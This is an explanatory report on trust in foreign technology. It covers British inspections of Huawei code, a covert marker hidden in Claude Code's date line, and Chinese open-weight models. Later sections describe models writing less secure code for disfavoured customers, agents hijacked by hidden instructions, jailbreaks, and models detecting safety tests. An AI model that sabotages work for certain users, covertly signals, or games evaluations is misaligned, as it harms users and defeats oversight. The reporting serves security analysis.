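The inspectors did find a lot of bad code. They completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. They reported significantly more in 2019, which the NCSC put down to better inspection and some particularly poor components. Many of the flaws were elementary, such as factory-set passwords and weak encryption.

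The centre looked especially closely at the software for a 4G base station. The software used OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network traffic and needs prompt updates because attackers study it. One version of the software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only 6 complete and 17 partial copies, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

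The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy or format data without checking that it will fit in the space available, a well-known weakness that attackers can use to break in. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions. In the code for a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, they still made up about 11% of direct calls to copy blocks of memory, 22% of those to copy text and 9% of those to format text.

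In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone checking the source code would have thought the rule against unsafe functions had been followed. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". The concealment was probably meant to get past Huawei's own quality checks, not to help Chinese intelligence.

Another case looked even more like sabotage. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line equipment, and operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei repaired the vulnerabilities within the agreed time, but the repair added a command that switched off other layers of protection. A suspicious inspector could easily have called this a backdoor, but the NCSC blamed poor repair procedures and "a complete lack of security awareness".

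British officials judged that the defects were not deliberate. Darroch had concluded in 2013 that genuine mistakes could explain everything found by then, and the NCSC said in the 2019 and 2020 reports that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. The pattern of defects supports this view, since the same basic errors appeared throughout the products, including many places where they would have been of little use to a spy.

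An accidental security hole is as useful to an attacker as a planted one, and a planted one would be easy to overlook among several hundred accidental ones. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that nobody could review more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. GCHQ also relied on other defences, such as designing the network so that outsiders could not easily reach the weak equipment.

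The board's verdict got worse as the inspectors learned more. In its *1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, it was satisfied that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it could offer only "limited assurance", because the inspectors could not trace the source code through to the network and because many products relied on another company's operating system. That system would go out of normal support in 2020, often years before the products were due for retirement.

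Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board said in 2019 that this was only a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) said that Huawei had repaired every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020, and that only a quarter of the circuit boards with the old operating system still needed attention. But the board saw no overall improvement in software quality.

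The NCSC could give even limited assurance about installed equipment only because the centre's inspectors already understood the defects fairly well from their work. They could not assume that this knowledge would apply to Huawei's next products, which different teams might build in different ways.

### Why Britain ordered the equipment out

These findings led to restrictions, but not at first to removal. In January 2020, the NCSC classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor (NCSC, 2020). The reasons included Huawei's poor engineering, Chinese cyberattacks on Britain, and a 2017 Chinese intelligence law that let the state order the company to act against British interests. The NCSC told operators to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of their networks and to limit it to 35% of the rest of a new 5G or full-fibre network. It did not want a lower limit, because depending on too few suppliers is also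 dangerous.

The United States then changed the conditions this advice was based on. It had put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019, but many products with less than 25% American content were exempt, and Huawei had stockpiled parts. In May 2020 the United States began requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed, if they used American technology to make them, as nearly all did.

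Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, or try to develop chips and design tools without American technology. NCSC analysts had little confidence in the redesign because of Huawei's record, and they called the second option "a truly Herculean task". Either way, the centre would have to examine unfamiliar products, perhaps built in a hurry with unfamiliar tools. The centre was also on the blacklist, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so under the rule Huawei could not legally send it the affected equipment or designs.

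On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that this and the January restrictions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. That November the centre moved to a separate company that was not on the blacklist, so that it could continue inspecting the remaining Huawei equipment.

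The sanctions were the deciding factor in the ban on new equipment. The NCSC had thought the risk manageable in January, and it cited no new discovery in Huawei's code when it changed its mind. The inspection results mattered indirectly, because a company with a better record might have persuaded the NCSC that it could redesign its products safely.

The sanctions explain the removal of existing equipment less well. The NCSC was still willing to manage the risks of products made before the new rule, though it worried that later sanctions might stop Huawei from maintaining them. Politics probably played a part. The US government had lobbied for a ban for more than a year, and 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled in March to demand one.

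According to *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, the NCSC's reasoning was plausible but made the earlier position look flimsy. That seems a little unfair, because the earlier position depended on inspectors being able to keep examining products they knew, which a third country then made impossible.

### Australia and the United States

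Australia did not try inspection. It kept Huawei out of its national broadband network in 2012, and in August 2018 it warned operators against 5G suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". The warning named no company, but it shut out Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE.

Mike Burgess, who ran Australia's signals intelligence agency, gave the technical argument that October. Older networks have a sensitive core and a less sensitive edge, and an operator can confine a risky supplier to the edge. Burgess argued that 5G removes this distinction, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it. The British thought operators could still keep the core and edge separate. The two countries disagreed much more about network design than about Huawei's code, so inspecting the code could not have settled the dispute.

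American politicians had dismissed inspection even earlier. In 2012 the House intelligence committee recommended keeping Huawei and ZTE out of American networks, largely because the companies would not explain their relations with the Chinese state. The committee did not attempt a full technical review of their products. It argued that finding every flaw in a complex product was a monumental task, and virtually impossible if a clever insider had planted some of them. The British results support at least the first of these claims.

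Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment in 2018. In 2020 it set up a program, widely known as "rip and replace", to reimburse small network operators for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment they already had. Many were rural companies that had chosen Huawei because it was cheap. The approved costs came to almost $5 billion, but Congress first provided only $1.9 billion. It did not make up the difference until December 2024, and some operators had to leave the equipment running in the meantime.

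Huawei has always denied working for the Chinese state. It told the British committee that its employees owned 98.6% of the company, and it told the American committee that it would be "immensely foolish" to risk its foreign business by getting involved in espionage. It also sued over the federal ban, arguing, as Kaspersky had, that the ban was a bill of attainder. A judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020, drawing on the Kaspersky ruling.

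Huawei also replies that the exclusions are protectionist. After the British decision, its spokesman in London said the matter was about American trade policy, not security. Donald Trump had made this easier to believe in May 2019, when he called Huawei very dangerous but suggested in the same remarks that it might be part of a trade deal with China. But no American company makes a full range of 5G radio equipment. The obvious winners were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea, although the sanctions also served a broader American aim of slowing China's progress in advanced technology.

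The committee pointed out in 2013 that almost any supplier would make components in China or buy them there, and it doubted that a ban on Chinese companies would give the protection its supporters expected. However, a ban does stop Huawei from updating and maintaining the network, which is how the company would most easily carry out an order from the Chinese government.

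## Claude Code and the hidden marker for Chinese users

For about three months in 2026, Claude Code, a programming tool from the American AI company Anthropic, secretly marked requests from some users who appeared to have links to China. Independent developers exposed the marker on 30 June, and Anthropic confirmed it within about a day. The marker was planted deliberately, and no public evidence shows a deliberately planted function in Kaspersky's antivirus software or Huawei's network equipment.

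### What Claude Code can reach

Claude Code is an AI agent that programmers run on their own computers. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the program reads and edits files, runs tests and other commands, installs software and sends finished code to a shared repository. It normally asks before running a command, but users can let it run many commands without asking. Its access is about as broad as an antivirus program's, and it also writes the customer's software.

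The language model, Claude, runs on remote servers. With each request, the program on the user's computer sends Claude a system prompt, which is a block of instructions and background information that users do not normally see.

Anthropic has blocked users in mainland China and Hong Kong since July 2024, and majority Chinese-controlled companies anywhere since September 2025, according to All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. Chinese programmers still use Claude Code. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai in January 2026 and found none using Chinese coding tools.

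Some connect through a VPN, which hides their location. Others use a proxy, a server that forwards their requests to Anthropic, and must enter its address in a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. Many legitimate companies change the same setting to send requests through their own gateway, where they can control spending and keep logs. Anthropic's documentation explains how to do this.

### Three bits in a line about the date

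The marker was in the line of the system prompt that tells Claude today's date. A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed it first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. A fuller analysis came the same day from Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, a web developer who had been checking the program for privacy problems. The code worked as follows:

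1. It looked at the address setting. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, it wrote the date normally and stopped.
2. Otherwise it compared the proxy's address with a list of 147 domains. These included Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, and many services that appeared to resell access to Claude. The first entry was simply "cn", so any address ending in .cn matched.
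3. It searched the address for 11 keywords, mostly the names of Chinese AI developers and their services, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot".
4. It checked whether the computer's clock was set to the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi.
5. It recorded the results in the punctuation of the date line.

The apostrophe in "Today's" showed what the address had matched. The examples with named addresses come from *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026), a second developer's check of the code.

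| Match | Example of an address | Character used |
|---|---|---|
| Neither list | A company's own gateway | Ordinary apostrophe (') |
| Domain list | proxyai.com | Right single quotation mark (’) |
| Keyword list | api.deepseek.com | Modifier letter apostrophe (ʼ) |
| Both lists | deepseek.cn | Modifier letter prime (ʹ) |

If the time zone was Chinese, the date had slashes instead of hyphens, so 2026-06-30 became 2026/06/30. Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. The apostrophes look nearly identical on a screen, but computers store them as different characters. Hiding a message in something that looks ordinary is called steganography.

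Schmalbach found a plain date line in version 2.1.90 and the marker in 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April. The marker was still there in 2.1.196 at the end of June. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that security researcher Adnane Khan independently confirmed it in three later versions.

The marker was a crude way to find Chinese users. It missed anyone who reached Anthropic's own address through a VPN, and a reseller who knew about it could avoid it by renaming the proxy and changing the clock. It would also have put slashes in the dates sent by an engineer in Shanghai who used a foreign employer's approved gateway.

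### An experiment against resale and copying

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, gave Anthropic's explanation in a post on X. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reported that he called the marker an experiment, begun in March to catch unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, the training of another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic had accused several Chinese companies of distillation. Shihipar said that the company had since introduced stronger defences and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". Version 2.1.197, released on 1 July, no longer contained the marker, but its public release notes did not mention the removal.

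The stated purpose is believable, because the lists consist largely of the resellers and AI companies that Anthropic would want to catch, and Belanger cites a Washington Post finding that $100-a-month subscriptions were being resold for as little as $12. The claim that removal was already planned is harder to assess. The marker was still in Thereallo's copy of the program, which Anthropic digitally signed on 29 June, the day before the exposure.

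Shihipar did not explain why Anthropic had kept the marker secret. Thereallo described it as "not a malicious feature" but thought the company could have documented it and sent the information in a clearly labelled field. That would probably have defeated the purpose, since a reseller's proxy could delete the field. Another option was to look for suspicious patterns in the traffic reaching Anthropic's own servers, which the company was already doing. Customers generally expect online services to check for fraud in this way, but not that a program with access to their files will hide messages in its punctuation.

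A week after the exposure, Anthropic had still not published a detailed account, as Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted, so outsiders do not know how its servers used the marker or how long they kept the results. Schmalbach had captured no live traffic, and pointed out that what reached Anthropic depended on what each proxy passed on.

### Alibaba's ban and the official warning

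On 3 July, news broke that Alibaba would ban its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) quotes an internal notice in which the company cited "back-door risks" and listed the tool as high-risk software. Alibaba told staff to use its own coding tool, Qoder, instead.

The ban made sense even if nobody at Alibaba feared sabotage. Anthropic had accused the company of distillation weeks earlier, and a source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if it were caught breaking Anthropic's terms. A tool that secretly reported Chinese connections made getting caught more likely.

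On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of a "security backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code. It said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without their consent (CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026)).

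The version numbers match what the developers had found. The reference to identifiers is less clear, because the notice did not explain it and the marker contained no name, account number or device number. The same part of the program could add the user's email address to the prompt, but in plain text.

The database advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the backdoor code. It also told organisations to restrict and monitor their programming tools' external connections. This advice was much milder than the American treatment of Kaspersky, since it let people switch to a newer version from the same supplier. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, took this as a sign that officials knew developers might not want to give up the tool.

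He also translated a popular post predicting that every major Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday, which did not happen. One of his readers added that Alibaba employees had previously had access to Claude in a cloud workspace separate from their own computers, but found it more convenient to run Claude Code directly. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates that isolating a risky tool works only if people are willing to put up with the isolation.

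Anthropic replied that people in China had never been authorised to use Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). This is a fair answer to complaints about losing access, but it does not address the complaint about secrecy. That complaint also concerned authorised users with their own gateways, because the program checked their addresses too.

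### Whether it was a backdoor

The marker fits the broad sense of "backdoor" that researchers use for AI models, because Anthropic added it deliberately, disguised it, and made it depend on the address setting.

In computer security, "backdoor" usually means a secret way past a system's access controls, such as a hidden password. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* applies this narrower definition and finds no hidden login, remote control, or theft of files or passwords. Penligent, a security company, prefers "covert classification channel", which is accurate but unlikely to be widely used. "Hidden tracker" is probably the best short name, and the marker was closer to spying than to sabotage.

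People had also used "backdoor" loosely about Chinese software, so the Chinese authorities were not stretching the word only because the supplier was American. In a post that Ding translated, a Chinese user recalled that Ant Design, an Alibaba collection of ready-made parts for websites, once contained a secret Christmas joke that covered the buttons on other companies' websites with snow on 25 December. Many users called it a backdoor, and some companies told their programmers to switch to something else.

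The narrow definition also gives limited comfort with a program like this one, because Anthropic, like Kaspersky, could do harm through an ordinary update without a secret entrance.

### Whether Chinese users got worse work

The code the developers published only identified users. It contained no instruction to write worse programs for them, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's servers or models did so in response to the marker.

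However, the evidence does not rule out sabotage, because the marked line was part of the prompt and the model received it too. If Anthropic had trained Claude to write insecure code whenever it saw the modifier letter prime, the marker would have triggered real sabotage. A tester could check for this by giving Claude the same programming tasks with all eight versions of the date line and comparing the results. Neither Thereallo nor Schmalbach published such a test.

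A suspicious user could also point to Anthropic's plan to covertly limit how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help with developing competing AI models. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic abandoned the plan in June 2026 after researchers objected, and that the company promised to make the limits visible. The plan concerned a type of work rather than a nationality, and nothing connects it to the marker, but it shows that an AI company may consider secretly making its model less useful to competitors.

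Claude Code also had a switch that added fake data to requests, according to *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), an article from the Chinese developer network CSDN. The fake data was meant to spoil the material for anyone using it to train another model. This was deliberate interference, but it targeted the copied training data, not the programmer's own project.

### Finding it without the source code

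Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source code. It ships a minified version, in which software has shortened the names and removed the spacing. A function named "checkProxy", for example, might become "Zup". This makes the code harder to read, but all the instructions are still there, and a patient reader can work out what each one does.

Anthropic had also scrambled the lists of domains and keywords, so a simple search for "deepseek" would have found nothing. But the program had to unscramble the lists to use them, so the code also contained the method and the key, the number 91. Once Thereallo found the function that wrote the date, decoding the lists was easy.

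As *Inside Claude Code* describes, Anthropic had accidentally published more than 512,000 lines of original source code with version 2.1.88 that spring, giving outsiders a much better view of the program. The leak did not expose the marker, which appeared three version numbers later. Developers had been reverse-engineering the program even before the leak, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), yet the marker went unreported for three months. Outsiders can inspect a closed program, but a state that relied on volunteers to do it might wait a long time for a warning.

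A company with its own gateway could also have found the marker by recording full requests and searching them for unusual characters, as Malwarebytes now recommends. It could also have replaced the date line before passing each request on. These methods work against a tool that secretly sends information out, but they would not reveal a weakness hidden in the code the model sends back.

A similar function would be far harder to find in a model's weights. Claude Code contained an explicit instruction to change the apostrophe if the address was on a list. A model could learn an equivalent rule in training, but there would be no list to decode and no function to trace. Comparing two versions of the model would not help much, because even harmless retraining can change most of the weights. An inspector would mainly have to run the model and hope to try an input that triggers the rule, such as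 a particular apostrophe. Outsiders cannot run Claude on their own machines, because Anthropic does not release the weights.

### Nvidia's chips and foreign security software

China had made a similar accusation a year earlier with much less evidence. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and said two weeks before the summons that it would allow them again.

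The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking. A bill introduced that May, the Chip Security Act, would have required a way to verify where exported chips were, but it had not become law. The regulator also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, but published no evidence of a backdoor in an H20.

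Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that August that building them in would be a gift to hackers. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may well have been worried about security, but they also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. That December, Nvidia announced optional software that could report a chip's location, and said it would publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines. Anthropic, by contrast, had not told its users about the marker or given them a choice about it.

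The other measure concerned security software. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using products from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. The stated worry was that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters relied on people briefed on the matter, and the authorities published neither an order nor any technical findings. Several of the firms named, including CrowdStrike, said they did not sell in China, so the effect may have been smaller than the list suggests.

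This was a stricter version of an old policy. In 2014, Chinese state media reported that the government's procurement office had approved five antivirus suppliers, all Chinese, leaving out Symantec and Kaspersky. China had therefore excluded Kaspersky three years before the United States did. Its apparent reasoning in 2026 also resembled the American case against Kaspersky, which was based on what a foreign government could order a supplier to do.

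China was most lenient in the case with the best evidence. Anyone could check the marker in Claude Code, and the official advice allowed users to upgrade. The authorities did not show that the H20 chip or the security software contained a planted function, yet they discouraged purchases of the chip and reportedly told companies to stop using the software. One likely reason is that Anthropic could delete the marker and outsiders could check the next version, whereas an American company would still be subject to American law after any update.

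## Chinese open-weight models in the United States

American officials have a similar worry about AI models from China. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Most are open-weight, so an American company can download one, run it on its own computers and adapt it, often without paying the developer. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a case study from the AI security company Hirundo. Companies build many of these models into other products. For example, the programming tool Cursor has a coding model built on Kimi, and Airbnb's customer service uses Qwen.

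### The House investigation

In April 2026, two U.S. House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Airbnb had reportedly chosen Qwen over American models to save money and time. The committees told Airbnb they had "serious concerns" about what this meant for its customers and their data, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

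In July, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar added the food delivery company DoorDash to their joint investigation. In their letter, which appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise, and that they spare companies from depending on a few American suppliers.

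In their joint report, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compared the models to the cheap Huawei equipment that Congress later paid small American carriers to replace, and argued that models could be even harder to remove. An engineer can find a radio on a mast, but anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

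The comparison with Huawei works well for price and dependence but less well for control, because Huawei has to keep updating its equipment, while a downloaded copy of Kimi changes only if its user changes it.

The committees also found that the "behavior and security properties" of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This modest claim is also true of American models. The committees received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may have evidence that outsiders cannot judge. There is plenty of public evidence against Chinese models, but most of it concerns other problems.

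| Alleged harm | Public evidence | Does running the weights locally prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data reaches China | Data flows from DeepSeek's own service | Yes, unless the model can use the internet |
| Censorship and propaganda | Refusals and slanted answers | No |
| Weak resistance to attackers | Tests of hijacking and jailbreaking | No |
| Help for hackers | Tests of attack skills, and a real attack | No |
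| Copying of American models | Government statements on distillation | No |
| Worse code for certain customers | Three tests by security companies | No |

Only the evidence about worse code resembles hidden sabotage.

The complaint about data mainly concerns hosted services. In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company.

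Some models censor criticism of China much more than others. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China, including that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving the critical claims. The drop was under 10 percentage points for ten of the models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) also found mixed results. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the evidence.

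Over several days in late September and early October 2026, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The model worked as its user intended, and the victims were the banks. The attack may be a reason to object to the release of such models, but banning American companies from using them would not stop a hacker.

The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory in September 2026 about distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers. The House committees say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Such copying would be a serious grievance for the American developers, but it would not make a Chinese model more dangerous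 to the company using it.

### What government evaluators measured

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

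CAISI also tested whether AI agents could be hijacked by instructions hidden in material they read during their work, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. In simulated workplaces, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

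CAISI described these results as shortcomings, not sabotage. A weakness to a well-known trick would be a poor backdoor for the Chinese government, because criminals and other governments could exploit it too.

A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. GLM-5.2 also resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American models, when CAISI's software tailored attacks to it. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it, without stating a malicious purpose, to develop attacks on part of the Chrome browser. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

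Other recent evaluations focused on capability. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Z.ai has since narrowed the gap. In September, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview,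 which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

CAISI ran the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers, so it tested what an American company would use if it hosted the weights itself. But none of the benchmarks it describes in the GLM-5.2 assessment repeated a task with only the customer's identity changed, so they would have missed a model that wrote worse code for particular customers.

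A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect evaluations, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). This supports the House finding, but the ability is not unique to Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had only recently come close to American ones in this respect.

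### Weaker code for certain customers

CrowdStrike, the American security company, looked for the kind of difference that CAISI's benchmarks would miss. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the full DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers ran the weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. The test worked as follows:

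1. They wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and encryption.
2. They changed the system prompt to say whom the code was for, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 variations, this made 6,050 different prompts.
3. They sent every prompt five times, because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250.
4. Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person rated 85 answers as a check, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

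R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% relative increase as "almost 50%". The researchers also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

In a follow-up test, researchers asked R1 to build a web application with a Uyghur theme. The application had working sign-up forms and an administrator's page, but it never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could see the users' data. A comparable website that R1 built for football fans had much less severe flaws.

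R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it.

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. The firm's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the code was for a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and its code was the most secure of the five models. Claude's code was 18% less vulnerable when it was for an agency.

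Booz Allen's results warrant caution. According to the firm's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)*, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs to score for vulnerabilities. The firm also claims that every Chinese model refused tasks directed against China "in all cases" while accepting matching tasks about Russia. That is hard to reconcile with its chart, which shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only 8% of the China-related tasks.

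Hirundo's test in October 2026 was stricter in one way, because it counted only flaws that a real attack could exploit. Luria and colleagues had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each named customer. The service was 19% more likely to be hackable when built for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. For a Hong Kong democracy group, it was 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets. Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, and these differences disappeared.

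Luria presents this as the first proof that the problem is in the weights. CrowdStrike had already run R1's weights directly, so that finding is less new than Hirundo suggests. The retraining result is new, but Hirundo sells the retraining.

### Planting, censorship or chance

Chance could explain some of the individual numbers. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each version of the system prompt. If the answers are independent, the difference between 19% and 27.2% has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. The Tibet result is therefore a little over two standard errors from zero, which would not be surprising for the largest of about 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike did not publish vulnerability rates for the other versions, so outsiders cannot check the whole pattern.

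Chance is a less convincing explanation for all the results together. CrowdStrike's significant results concerned subjects that China censors, and two other companies later found differences in other Chinese models. Describing the customer does not normally seem to matter. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral requests with requests from eight industries, including defence and government, using models that included R1 and Qwen3. Automatic scanners found flaws in 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the industry ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the study did not use politically sensitive words. The scanners also missed many flaws. Human reviewers found flaws in 24 of 90 programs sampled from categories in which the scanners had found none.

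CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is a side effect of censorship training. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek presumably trained R1 to avoid or criticise certain subjects. R1 may have learned to associate those subjects with bad behaviour in general, including bad programming. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere.

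Such effects can also stay hidden until a particular context triggers them. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models behaved well in a standard evaluation but gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned coding. In this experiment, training on bad code led to bad answers, the reverse of the effect CrowdStrike proposed, so the result makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible without confirming it.

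Deliberate sabotage cannot be ruled out. Chinese hackers have long targeted Tibetan and Uyghur groups, so a saboteur might well want those groups to have insecure software. But R1's behaviour would be a strange way to achieve this. It refused nearly half of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, which would drive the intended victims to another model. A competent saboteur would also probably want working code with one subtle vulnerability, whereas R1 made obvious mistakes. Its code for a Tibetan financial institution, for example, was not valid PHP, the requested language.

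The side effect therefore seems the best explanation for R1. It fits Qwen3-Coder's result for the US government less well, because Chinese censorship rules would not obviously lead a model to write worse administrative software for an American agency. The model may associate the US government with hostility to China, or the small number of scored tests may have exaggerated the effect. Hirundo's retraining does not show which explanation is correct, since it could have removed a planted rule along with the political training.

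No public source has shown planted sabotage in a released Chinese model. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had specifically trained R1 to write insecure code. Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof of intentional flaws and that the models "did not generate backdoors". Luria nevertheless describes both companies' results as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made.

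A company that uses these models for programming has good reason to test the code they write, whoever or whatever caused the flaws.

### Why testing the weights is not enough

An American company can do much more with a model's weights than with a hosted service. It can run the model offline, record everything it writes, repeat a test thousands of times and retrain it. CrowdStrike could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause of the refusals only because it had the weights.

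Weights are the end product of training and do not include the training text or a record of how the developer used it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) therefore distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data.

Without the training data, an American laboratory cannot repeat the training and compare the result with the published model. It also cannot remove suspicious examples and retrain to see whether a particular behaviour disappears. It can try to infer what the data contained, but many different datasets could produce models that behave the same way in every test it runs.

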